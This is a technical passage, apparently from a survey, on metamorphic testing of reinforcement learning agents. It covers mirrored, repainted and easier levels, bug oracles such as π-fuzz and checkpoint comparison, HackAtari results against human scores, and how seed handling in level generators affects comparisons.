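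A symmetry can also be approximate. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto describe a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, so that moving east in one cell is equivalent to moving north in its partner. They suppose that a move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and a move north with probability 0.8, and that the agent stays put when a move fails. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, an agent next to the goal has an expected return of 0.989 if its last move is east and 0.976 if it is north. A tester who required exactly equal returns would report a violation here even though the agent made no error.

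Ravindran and Barto also bound how much return an agent can lose by treating such near-twins as identical. If the merged problem uses average probabilities and rewards, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2).

K_r is the largest error in the rewards, K_p is the largest total error in the transition probabilities, and δ is the range of the rewards in the merged problem. In the grid these are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85, and the bound comes to 8.65. No policy can earn more than 1, so the bound is useless for setting a tolerance here. The tester would do better to measure the returns of a policy known to be good in both levels.

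### Changing only the appearance

Repainting a level changes only the picture the agent sees, leaving the states, probabilities and rewards the same. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments that fixed one decision process and varied only its observations, to isolate the harm of relying on irrelevant observational features.

Let w(s) be the picture of state s in the source level and w′(s) its picture in the follow-up level. The predicted relation is invariance of the actions:

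π(a | w′(s)) = π(a | w(s)) for every state s and action a.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same equation as a definition. They call a transformation optimality-invariant if it preserves the agent's action probabilities and estimate of future return, and they penalize the agent during training whenever a supposedly harmless change alters either one. The equation makes sense as a training target, but it would be circular as a tester's definition. A new background would stop counting as harmless as soon as an agent reacted to it, so no agent could fail the test. The tester has to establish from the generator's code that the decision process is unchanged, and only then predict that the agent will act the same way.

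Ties also cause problems here, because an agent may switch between two equally good routes when the lighting changes. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) avoids this by comparing the costs of plans. If an agent completes a task with plan θ, its new plan θ′ after a change to the materials, lighting or decorations should not have a lower cost: C(θ′) ≥ C(θ). A lower cost would mean that the original plan was suboptimal. This relation alone does not flag an agent that does worse after the change. But a cosmetic change can be reversed, so the tester can also apply the relation with the two scenes swapped, and the two tests together require the costs to be equal.

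Flipping the picture does not preserve the task. Raileanu and colleagues point out that if only the observation is flipped, the rewards for left and right swap from the agent's point of view. Pressing "right" then moves the character left on the screen. Flips can also damage text in the scene. In *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) give the example of the word "Slow" painted on a road, which becomes unreadable in a mirrored photograph. They mirrored a map of labelled regions instead. A game tester can similarly mirror the layout inside the generator and then redraw the picture.

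A flipped picture with unflipped controls still fits the definition of repainting, since the underlying decision process is the same. The definition therefore needs another condition, and Irpan and Song (2019) supply one in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. A single policy should be optimal in all the training and test levels, and the agent should receive the information it needs to choose the best action. Flipped pictures break this condition if one image can come from two situations that call for opposite moves, because no policy based on that image is right in both.

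The condition also applies to physical changes. In Irpan and Song's example, a simulated robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. Changing the gravity changes the best action, but the new gravity can't be inferred from a single observation, so a policy without memory can't be optimal at both settings.

### When colour carries meaning

Whether recolouring a level preserves its task depends on what the colours do in the game. In a maze with red and blue keys, for example, a key's colour determines which doors it opens.

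If the tester swaps red and blue on every key and door, each key still matches the color of the doors it opens, and the agent should take the same route as before. If the tester paints a single red key blue but the key still opens red doors, the agent can find this out only by trying the key. An agent that takes the key to a blue door has made a reasonable choice, so its failure there is not a fault.

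Colours can also have a meaning that comes only from training. Suppose red tiles have always been deadly and blue tiles safe, and the tiles otherwise look alike. Swapping the colours without changing which tiles are deadly leaves the decision process intact, but the colours now mean the opposite of what the agent learned. No single policy is optimal in both levels. If the deadly tiles also had spikes, such a policy would exist, and the tester could fairly expect the agent to avoid spikes of any colour.

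Sometimes the colour may be the goal, as with Langosco and colleagues' yellow line. We can't tell from the decision process whether it is, because the training levels are consistent with both interpretations.

### Moving the goal

When a tester moves the coin in a CoinRun level, different moves become correct, so the actions should be neither invariant nor equivariant. What survives is the specification, which is to collect the coin. It can be written as a function v that takes the first and last states of an episode and returns 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The relation is that success in the source level should carry over:

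if v(s₀, s_T) = 1, then v(s₀′, s_T′) = 1.

Equal return would be the wrong expectation, because discounting makes a coin worth more the sooner the agent can reach it.

A tester may want to say something about the route as well. Valle and colleagues do so for a robot whose target object moves by a distance ‖Δp‖. They require that the distance d between the old and new paths satisfy

α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖.

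The lower bound catches a robot that keeps heading for the old position, much as the CoinRun agents did, and the upper bound catches one that overreacts. These bounds are reasonable for an arm above an open table but not for a maze. In the original grid above, a goal at (2, 1) is one move from the start. If the tester moves it two cells to the right, behind the wall, the goal is five moves away, by a route through the upper row.

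Moving a goal can also make the level impossible. No policy can reach a goal inside the wall at (3, 1), so the relation must apply only to levels that have a solution. In a grid, a short search shows whether a solution exists. Checking this takes more work in a platform game with jumps and moving monsters, and Langosco and colleagues put the coin only in places the character could reach.

Moving a coin can make it harder to get even if it stays reachable. If the coin is now on a ledge above lava, an agent that heads for it and dies may have the right goal but lack the skill to reach it. The tester could keep only the levels that an independently trained expert solves about as often as the originals, or record whether the agent heads for the coin at all. Without a control like these, the pass rate doesn't distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal, and the two have different remedies.

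### Different actions, same end state

Tasks with several steps often have many correct solutions, even when nothing has moved. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) handles this by comparing end states. It tests language models that carry out office tasks by calling software tools. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer named Bob, and the database lists one flight at 500 and another at 300. A program then checks that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight, regardless of what the agent searched for or in which order.

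The transformations change the instruction, for example by using synonyms, reordering the constraints or adding irrelevant information. The metamorphic relation is that the goal check should give the same result for both versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9 percent of 160 episodes with the original instructions and 88.1 percent of 160 episodes with the more heavily altered ones, a difference of 14 failures. The size of the effect is uncertain because the benchmark has only 20 tasks and half the episodes also included deliberate tool faults.

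A fall in the average can also understate the number of violations, because any tasks that went from failure to success would partly cancel out those that went from success to failure. Comparing each altered episode with its original would show how many results changed.

For levels, end-state comparison is the natural way to test a moved goal, and it also handles ties in mirrored and repainted levels. However, it passes agents that succeed by luck. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent 1.7 metres tall that misjudges a 2-metre door as 1.8 metres high and still gets through. In CoinRun, an agent that just runs to the right also bumps into many of the coins, so a pass is weak evidence that an agent was looking for the coin.

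Comparing whole paths catches some of what comparing end states misses, but the tester has to choose a tolerance. Valle and colleagues compared 9,320 pairs of runs, starting only from runs in which the robot had succeeded. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, 77 percent of the pairs violated a relation, compared with 25 percent at 30 centimetres. These totals mostly reflect the choice of thresholds, which the researchers had placed near the 20th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. But even at 30 centimetres, the relations flagged 882 runs that the usual success check had passed. Two experts reviewed a sample of the failures and found collisions and unstable movements among those that only the relations had caught.

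### Did the agent ever promise to handle mirrored levels?

Suppose a trained CoinRun agent fails when someone mirrors its levels. If the physics and controls treat left and right alike, the mirrored level is isomorphic to the original, so an optimal agent would earn the same return in both. But in every training level the character started on the left and the coin lay to the right. One can object that nothing specified how the agent should perform when it has to run left. Unlike a sine program, it has no definition from which such a relation would follow. It was rewarded in levels that run rightwards, and it does well in those. Irpan and Song assume that training and test levels come from the same distribution, and the CoinRun generator never produces a mirrored level.

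The objection is right about training. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that many policies may fit the data an agent has observed, but few generalize to the true mechanisms of the underlying process. The isomorphism between the two levels guarantees that an equivariant optimal policy exists for them together, but it doesn't lead training to find that policy.

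Whether the failure is a fault, though, depends on what the designer intended. If the designer wanted an agent that collects coins wherever they are, the agent doesn't do its job. The training levels didn't settle whether it should run left, which explains the fault but doesn't excuse it. If the designer only wanted an agent for a game that always runs rightwards, the failure only limits where the agent can be used. The designer should therefore say which levels are in scope before the test, because it is too easy to declare the failures out of scope afterwards.

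An agent may fail in mirrored levels because it always runs right, or because it looks for the coin but never learned to jump left, so failure there does not show which cue it follows. Moving the coin within a level that still runs left to right separates these two cases better, because the skills learned in training still apply.

A designer can build left-right symmetry into the network, so that training on rightward levels also determines how the agent behaves on leftward ones. Van der Pol and colleagues constrain the network's weights so that its action probabilities are equivariant whatever it learns. Their networks learned faster than ordinary ones on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, a grid world and the video game Pong. A CoinRun agent with full left-right equivariance would pass the mirrored test by construction, even if it had learned to run to the wall and ignore the coin,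 because in the mirrored level it would run to the opposite wall, where the coin now is.

The objection is much weaker when the transformed situations occur in training. Tappler and colleagues studied agents that play Pac-Man, a maze game in which walls, food and ghosts can lie in any direction. They extracted simple rules from each trained agent's behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there". They then rotated each rule by 90 degrees to cover the other directions and forced the agent to obey the full set. If the agent had already learned the rule in every direction, enforcing the set would not change its behaviour.

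Depending on the maze, between 8 and 16 percent of these rule sets significantly raised the agent's score. When the researchers blocked or forced actions at random, at most 2 percent of the attempts significantly raised it. Combining the useful rule sets raised the average score in the smallest maze from 1,024 to 1,269, while training for twice as long left it at 1,018. These agents had met walls on every side, but they treated them unevenly, which lowered their scores even in the game they were trained on.

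The results were less clear in five driving simulations, where the relations included swapping left and right lane changes. In three of them, random rule sets revealed more weaknesses than the ones based on symmetry. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not describe those environments well, or that the agents had a different kind of weakness there. Left and right are interchangeable on a road only if the rules and rewards are the same for both, and even a small bonus for keeping to the right would break the symmetry.

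## Easier levels as a test of the agent

Mirroring or repainting a level makes a good test only if the tester can establish that the two levels are equivalent. Often the tester knows only that a change makes the level no harder, which is enough for a one-sided test. If the agent succeeds in the original level and fails in the easier one, it has failed in a level that a better agent would have solved.

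Suppose an agent drives a simulated car through heavy traffic without crashing, and the tester then removes one of the cars ahead of it. The same driving would still be safe, so if the agent now crashes, it made an avoidable mistake. An agent that crashes in the heavy traffic but gets through the lighter traffic has not violated the relation.

A crash counts against the agent only if it was avoidable, since a car boxed in by traffic may crash whatever the driver does. In *Debugging a Policy* (2022), Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues therefore count a situation as a bug only if some other policy would do better in it. Finding that other policy can be as hard as solving the task optimally. The one-sided test avoids this search because the agent's own success in the harder level proves that the easier one has a solution.

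### Relaxations and bugs

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a testing method in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. They work with single game states, but a tester can treat any state as the start of a level.

Let φ be a failure condition, such as a crash. A run fails if it ever reaches a state where φ holds. Let P_φ(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts from s, and let P*_φ(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. Then s is a bug in π if

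P_φ(π, s) > P*_φ(s).

By this definition an agent that crashes in 3 percent of runs has a bug if the best possible policy crashes in 2 percent.

A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy π_s, there is a policy π_t that succeeds from t under every random seed for which π_s succeeds from s. The seed fixes the chance events during play, such as when other cars join the road. In the traffic example, π_t can drive as π_s did when the extra car was there.

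Now suppose that t relaxes s, but the agent fails more often from t. Then

P_φ(π, t) > P_φ(π, s) ≥ P*_φ(s) ≥ P*_φ(t),

so t is a bug. The first inequality is what the tester observed. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one. For the third, take the best policy for s. The definition supplies a policy for t that succeeds under every seed where the first one did, so the best policy for t fails no more often. If the agent crashes in 10 percent of runs with the extra car and 30 percent without it, at least 20 of those 30 points were avoidable.

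Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, so Eniser and colleagues also define a seed-bug, which concerns a single seed and takes less computation to check. A run from t under seed r is a seed-bug if it fails although some other policy would have succeeded from t under r. If the agent succeeds from s under r, then by the definition of relaxation some policy succeeds from t under r, so the agent's failure from t under r is a seed-bug.

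A seed-bug may not be a flaw in the agent's policy. For example, a driver might change lanes to pass a slow car, which is the right choice under 99 seeds in 100. Under the remaining seed, another car joins that lane at the wrong moment and they crash. A policy that stayed behind the slow car would have avoided the crash, but only by luck, and it would do worse overall.

The fixed-seed version also requires the seed to produce the same random outcomes in both levels, apart from the intended change. As with two versions of a generator, making one fewer random draw can change all the later ones, so removing a car may produce worse traffic further on. If it does, the easier level is no longer a relaxation of the original under that seed.

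The definition becomes very broad when play has no chance events. As Eniser and colleagues point out, t then relaxes s whenever t has any solution. If missing the coin counts as failure, moving the coin to any reachable place in a CoinRun level without chance events would be a relaxation, even if the new place is far harder to reach. "No harder" in the formal sense means only that a solution still exists, and a bug is a failure that some policy could have avoided, even if the agent had no chance to learn that policy.

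### How π-fuzz searches for bugs

Eniser and colleagues call their tool π-fuzz, after fuzzing, the practice of testing a program on randomly altered inputs. It builds a varied pool of test states and then checks each one.

1. The tool picks a state from the pool, or sometimes a fresh starting state, and takes a random number of steps from it. In some of these walks it draws the actions from the agent's own policy, because purely random actions can quickly lead to hopeless positions.
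2. It adds the state where the walk ended to the pool if that state differs enough from every state already there.
3. When the pool is complete, it runs the agent from each state under one seed.
4. If the agent fails, the tool makes the state harder with one random change and runs the agent again under the same seed. If the agent survives the harder version, its failure in the original state was a seed-bug. Otherwise the tool tries another change, up to 500 times.

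The search starts from a failure and looks for a harder state that the agent survives. An extended version also takes the pool states where the agent succeeds and makes them easier, again up to 500 times. It reports every failure that results.

To find full bugs, the tool runs the agent 50 times from the pool state and 50 times from each harder version. It reports a bug if the agent fails less often in a harder version. The proof assumes exact failure probabilities, but 50 runs give only rough estimates. Suppose the agent has a 10 percent chance of crashing in any run, from the pool state or a harder version, and crashes in 5 of the 50 runs from the pool state. For each harder version, there is then about a 43 percent chance that it crashes fewer than 5 times. After a few harder versions, the tool is almost certain to report a bug, even if the crashes were unavoidable. Eniser and colleagues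 judged 50 runs reasonable after limited experiments and left proper confidence bounds to future work.

### Results in three games

The researchers designed the changes by hand for three games. This took little knowledge of how to play them well.

| Game | Task | Easier version | Harder version | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | drive a two-lane road without crashing | remove a car ahead | add a car at a safe distance | 21, with a best possible of about 30 |
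| LunarLander | land a spacecraft on its legs | lower the ground | raise the ground to a safe height | 175, with a best possible of 200 |
| BipedalWalker | walk to the end of rough terrain | smooth the terrain | roughen the terrain | 302, with 300 for reaching the end |

Highway is small enough for a computer to work out exactly which states are bugs. Averaged over eight test runs, a perfect oracle found 588.7 bugs and 79.8 seed-bugs in the pool. The relaxation method found 553.2 of the bugs (94 percent) and 71.2 of the seed-bugs (89 percent). There are far fewer seed-bugs because the basic seed-bug check skips every state that the agent survives under the one seed tried, and the agent often crashes in those states under other seeds.

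Eniser and colleagues also tried a rule that resembles the action-matching tests for repainted levels. It reports a bug if the agent's first action differs from the one that worked in a harder version. Counting only its correct reports, this rule found 40.3 seed-bugs in Highway, about half the total, so many of the agent's mistakes evidently come after its first move.

In LunarLander, at least half of the agent's failures in the pool were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a bug would have been wrong at least half the time. About 98 percent of the seed-bugs that the basic check reported also passed the 50-run test for full bugs, so little was lost in that game by relying on seed-bugs, which take less computation to confirm.

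### Why small changes work best

An agent that succeeds in a level will probably succeed again if the tester makes the level much easier, and an agent that fails will probably fail again if the level becomes much harder. Neither result reveals a bug. A violation occurs when the agent fails in a level but succeeds in a harder one, for example when it crashes among five cars but not among six. The risk of crashing still rises with traffic overall, so violations are more likely between levels of similar difficulty than between an almost empty road and a jam. π-fuzz therefore makes only one change at a time.

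Small changes have another advantage, which Eniser and colleagues do not discuss. Cars join and leave the highway at random, so the agent has probably seen many roads with one car fewer. If it crashes on such a road, unfamiliarity with the scene is unlikely to be the cause.

### Relaxations that a program can derive

Designing the changes by hand is easy when a game has obstacles to remove, but harder in general. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba et al., 2023) automates this step for classical planning, where a formal description lists every variable and action, each action has a cost, and nothing happens by chance. A typical example is moving packages between cities by truck.

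Let h*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from s, and c_π(s) the cost of the agent's plan, which is infinite if the agent never reaches the goal. A state t is a bug if c_π(t) > h*(t). The method uses a dominance function D, which puts a number on how much easier t is than s:

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t).

A program computes D from the problem's description. It divides the variables into groups, works out a function for each group and adds the results. The test then reports t as a bug whenever the agent can solve s and

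c_π(s) − c_π(t) < D(s, t).

Suppose the optimal plan for t uses at least 3 fewer units than the optimal plan for s, and the agent uses 10 units in each state. The optimal plan for s uses at most 10 units, so the optimal plan for t uses at most 7, and the agent wastes at least 3 units in t. A plain relaxation test would miss this because the agent did no worse in the easier state.

D can also be negative, which allows t to be compared with an easier state. Let s be t with an obstacle removed, and suppose the agent could always get around the obstacle using 2 extra units. If it uses 10 units in s and 13 in t, it wasted at least 1 unit in t.

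Eisenhut and colleagues tested neural networks built for planning problems. Their simplest oracle changes one variable of a test state at a time and compares the state with up to 10 altered versions. It reported 42.7 percent of the test states as bugs in a satellite-scheduling domain and 11.0 percent in Gripper, where a robot carries balls. A second oracle stores the best known cost for every state it encounters and uses D to pass improvements on to related states. Combined with ordinary search for better plans, it reported 58.1 and 84.1 percent in the same two domains. Another oracle did better than this combination in only one of the nine domains, Blocksworld, which involves stacking blocks.

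The automation depends on the formal description. A game engine usually has none, so for a platform game the tester would still have to design the relaxations by hand.

### Other checkpoints as the comparison

A tester can also look for another policy that avoids the failure in the same level, which would show that the failure was avoidable. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses checkpoints, the intermediate versions of the network saved during training, as the other policies. If any of 20 selected checkpoints reaches the goal from some state at a lower cost than the policy under test, that state counts as a bug.

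A checkpoint can help reveal a bug even if its plan is worse overall or never reaches the goal. Suppose the tested policy goes from state A through state B to the goal, and a checkpoint finds a shorter way from A to B before getting stuck. Following the checkpoint to B and the tested policy from there gives a better plan, so A is a bug. Sievers and colleagues find such combinations by recording the lowest known cost of reaching the goal from every state that any of the policies visits.

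In Blocksworld, the extended version of this oracle reported as bugs 68.5 percent of the states from which the tested policy reached the goal, compared with 33.4 percent for the best earlier oracle. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, it reported only 5.3 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for the earlier oracle, probably because the checkpoints were too similar. The tested policy alone solved 7 of the 43 Sokoban tasks, and together with nine checkpoints it solved 8.

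Like any differential test, this one misses shared errors, and checkpoints from one training process can share errors because they learned from the same levels. If the goal in those levels was always in the farthest dead end, most checkpoints would probably go there, and comparing those checkpoints would not reveal the error.

Testing can also help during training. *On Picking Good Policies*, which supplied the networks for Sievers and colleagues, uses testing to select the least buggy checkpoint. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies policy testing within reinforcement learning.

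### Atari games made easier

These oracles show that a failure was avoidable but not why it happened. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used easier versions of Atari games to argue that agents fail because they rely on shortcuts. Atari games are fixed programs, not level generators, but they contain incidental regularities too.

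The clearest example is Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle moves up or down toward the ball, so its height predicts the ball's, and an agent could follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents do this, although maps of the image regions that influence an agent highlight the ball and both paddles.

The source code of the games is not public, so Blüml and colleagues change values in the console's memory while a game runs. For Pong, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, their program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball, then moves as usual. This should not make the game harder, but the agent can no longer tell where the incoming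 ball is from the opponent's position.

A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, so the score runs from −21 to 21. An agent trained with the common algorithm PPO scored 18 against the normal opponent and −15 against the one that stands still. Four of the other five pixel-based agents also fell from a positive score to −13 or lower. The exception, IMPALA, which has a larger network, went from 9 to 6.

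The full collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested their agents on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes for each agent on each version. All the agents had trained only on the original games, in most cases for 200 million frames. *JAXtari* (2026) offers a cleaner way to change the games, because it rebuilds them as code that a tester can edit directly.

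They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, each with one variation. The table lists scores for some of these games, with the original first and the variation second.

| Variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
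| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. The researchers subtract a random player's score before they calculate the change. By raw score, IMPALA lost more than half on nine games. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where its score rose from 45 to 62 on the variation but the random player averaged 90.

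Some agents receive a list of objects and positions instead of pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still affected them. The best of them, which uses decision trees, lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games.

These results are hard to reconcile with the rule that small changes work best. By that reasoning, a change as large as removing every danger from Kangaroo should hardly affect a good player, but both agents in the table dropped to zero. The rule assumes that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a level gets easier, which isn't true if the agent depends on something the tester removed.

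### What the human scores show

An easier level is also unfamiliar to the agent. The Kangaroo agents had never played without monkeys, so they may have failed because the screen looked unfamiliar rather than because they relied on a cue.

Blüml and colleagues compare the agents with people. They accept that an agent that fails in a harder version of its game may just adapt badly. They therefore chose variations in which people do at least as well as before, and argue that a drop in an agent's performance in these variations reveals faulty reasoning.

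Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the variation for 15. The paper gives 128 participants in some places and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers removed those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The appendix does not account for the figure of 134. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation replaces two banks with police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

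For several games, human scores are strong evidence that the agents' failures were avoidable. In Frostbite and Seaquest, for example, beginners scored thousands of points on versions where PPO and IMPALA scored almost nothing. The argument is the same as with the checkpoints, except that the other policy is a person.

It is weaker evidence that the agents relied on shortcuts. People know before they start that a stopped car can't run anyone over, whereas an agent has only what it learned in training. The participants may also have had a hint, since the paper's example instruction page, for Freeway, states that all cars are stopped. Everyone played the variation last, after almost half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may be due to learning.

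The participants also showed little skill in some games. In Boxing they scored −3 on the original and −1 on the variation, while a random player scored about 1 on both. They "maintained" this level, but that doesn't show whether a skilled player would cope with the new colour. In Pong, people still lost heavily to the opponent that stood still, by about as much as the agents whose scores had collapsed.

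A few variations also change which points are available. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, so removing the monkeys makes the game safer but takes away a source of reward. Nobody has shown that PPO's original 13,525 points are possible without them. The score of zero is still a failure, since people averaged 2,431. But the game rewards punching monkeys, so an agent that learned to do it took a shortcut only in a loose sense.

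Other results suggest that agents fail partly because the levels are unfamiliar. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel removes no obvious cue, yet it cut the score of DQN, an older type of agent, from 4,173 to 1,314. PPO's score did not fall. But agents do not fail at every unfamiliar sight. In Breakout, PPO did as well as before when all the bricks turned red, but its score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red.

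A larger change is therefore more likely to remove a cue the agent relies on, but also more likely to make the agent fail because the situation is unfamiliar. Removing one car from a highway will seldom remove a cue, but it leaves an ordinary scene, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain a crash. Stopping all the traffic or removing every enemy is more likely to remove a cue, but it leaves the agent in a game it has never seen.

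Pong comes closest to avoiding this problem. Blüml and colleagues targeted a specific cue, the opponent's position. Their edit keeps the opponent still, which breaks its link to the ball, and leaves the ball, the agent's paddle and the rules unchanged. But the agents had never faced a still opponent. An agent that follows the opponent should move its paddle to the opponent's fixed height. One that fails only because the situation is unfamiliar could miss in any direction, so the final score isn't enough to tell the two apart.

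## Comparing agents across seeds, versions and reimplementations

In the tests so far, an experimenter changes a level and works out what a good agent should do in it. The experimenter can also take two batches of levels from different sources and compare the same agent's average score on each.

Let J(π; G, S) be the average return of policy π on the levels that generator G makes from a set of seeds S. Suppose π was trained on these levels, and let S′ be a set of seeds it has not encountered. We can then make three comparisons.

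- **New seeds.** Compare J(π; G, S) with J(π; G, S′). A drop reveals that the agent memorized levels.
- **A changed version.** Compare J(π; G, S′) with J(π; G′, S′), where G′ is an edited version of G. A drop reveals that the agent depends on something the edit changed.
- **An independent reimplementation.** Compare J(π; G, S′) with J(π; H, S′), where a different author wrote H from a description of the task without seeing the code of G. A drop reveals that the agent depends on some habit of the first author that the second doesn't share.

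All three readings assume that the new levels are no harder, which needs evidence of its own. In the toy maze with eight dead ends, where the original generator always puts the goal in the farthest one, the expected scores are easy to work out:

| Policy | Training seeds | New seeds | New version, different wall colours | New version, goal in a random dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replays memorized routes | 100% | low | low | low |
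| walks to the farthest dead end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| walks to the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing the agent on the version with different wall colours won't reveal this cue, because a changed version tests only what changed. If someone updates the artwork and the agent's performance doesn't drop, they have learned only that the agent doesn't depend on the old artwork.

Both batches also have to use the same agent. Suppose a second generator always puts the goal in the nearest dead end, and an experimenter trains a new agent on each generator. Each agent can score 100 percent on its own generator by following that generator's cue, but both may score zero if the experimenter swaps them. Several of the studies below train a separate agent for each version, which is a reasonable way to compare versions as training environments but can't show what a given agent relies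 on.

### New seeds

Cobbe and colleagues found in CoinRun that the gap between scores on training levels and new levels closes as the number of training levels grows. However, lower scores on the training levels can also narrow the gap. With a smaller network than the one used for the earlier figures, going from 100 to 16,000 training levels cut the gap from 33 points to 2, and about a third of that reduction came from lower training scores.

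The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game. In the same paper's random mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels scored 99.2 percent on those levels but 87.5 percent on new ones. The gap disappeared at 128,000 training levels.

*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) still uses this comparison. It describes 3,000 CoinRun agents, each trained on 20 levels and tested on 500 unseen ones, and measures generalization by the score on the unseen levels. An agent that runs to the right-hand end of the level and ignores the coin can score very well on this measure.

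### How one random draw changes every level

As noted earlier, the same seed may give unrelated levels in two versions of a generator. This happens because a typical generator takes all its random numbers from a single stream, in the order in which the code asks for them:

```
def make_level(seed):
    rng   = Random(seed)
    goal  = rng.pick(1, 8)    # 4
    enemy = rng.pick(1, 8)    # 1
    key   = rng.pick(1, 8)    # 6
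```

Suppose the stream for seed 7 begins 4, 1, 6, 3. The goal then goes in dead end 4, the enemy in 1 and the key in 6. Now a programmer adds a random sky colour, which should make no difference to the task:

```
def make_level(seed):
    rng   = Random(seed)
    sky   = rng.pick(1, 8)    # 4, the new line
    goal  = rng.pick(1, 8)    # 1
    enemy = rng.pick(1, 8)    # 6
    key   = rng.pick(1, 8)    # 3
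```

The generator now uses the random number that used to place the goal for the sky, the enemy's number for the goal, and so on down the list. Seed 7 therefore gives a different maze problem, and if the agent fails in it, the sky may not be the cause.

Putting the new line last would fix this small example, but not a game where monsters draw from the same stream during play, because their movements would change instead. Loops cause the same problem even when the list of components stays the same. If the code keeps drawing positions until it finds an empty cell, one extra wall can make the loop run longer and shift every draw after it.

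One remedy is to give each component its own stream, with a starting number computed from the seed and the component's name:

```
def make_level(seed):
    goal  = stream(seed, "goal").pick(1, 8)
    enemy = stream(seed, "enemy").pick(1, 8)
    key   = stream(seed, "key").pick(1, 8)
    sky   = stream(seed, "sky").pick(1, 8)    # affects nothing above
```

When each component of a generator has its own random stream, adding or deleting one doesn't change the random draws of the others. An extra draw inside a component still shifts that component's later draws, so a large component may need several streams. Converting an existing generator to separate streams changes all its levels once, so the programmer should convert it before anyone trains an agent whose results have to stay comparable.

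The other remedy is to save a finished level as data and edit the data:

```
level = make_level(7)         # old version
save(level, "level7")

edited = load("level7")
edited.sky = 5
run(agent, edited)
```

Editing copies of old levels works with any generator that can save its levels and load them again, however much its random draws depend on each other. But it tests only the edit, so it misses any other, unintended effects the new version has on its levels.

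An experimenter can also compare averages over many seeds instead of matching levels, but needs enough levels to detect a real difference.

### Three versions of a card game

Experimenters don't need to match seeds if a generator has so few possible outputs that they can test them all. In 2025, researchers used this approach with a card game that teaches players about sleep apnoea. The player debates computer-controlled characters, and a generator gives each character three of seven attributes, such as high blood pressure or a sleeping position, so there are only 35 combinations.

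One version of the generator picks the attributes at random. Two others use a genetic algorithm to choose attributes based on the player's performance, one adjusting more gently than the other. The researchers kept the game rules, the learning algorithm and a set of 20 initial networks fixed, and trained each network separately on each version for a million actions.

They then tested the agents on all 35 combinations. The best agents from the adaptive versions won 97 percent of their games, and the best from the random version won 94 percent. These results compare how well the versions train agents. In another test, agents from all three versions faced 1,000 characters from the random generator and 1,000 from one of the adaptive ones. Agents from each version did about equally well against both sets, so there was no sign that they depended on the version they had trained on.

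There was little reason to expect such a dependence. Adaptation mostly affects when each attribute appears during training. Over a whole training run on the adaptive version used in the further test, each attribute appeared in about 42 percent of characters, close to the three in seven expected from random choice. All three versions also used the same cards and the same 35 combinations, so the test could not detect an agent that relied on a regularity in them.

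### Toybox and the enemies in Amidar

Atari games have far too many situations to list. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rewrites three of these games from scratch: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A tester can pause a Toybox game, export its state as data, edit the data and resume play. The team used this, for example, to vary the ball angles and bricks in Breakout and the enemies in Amidar.

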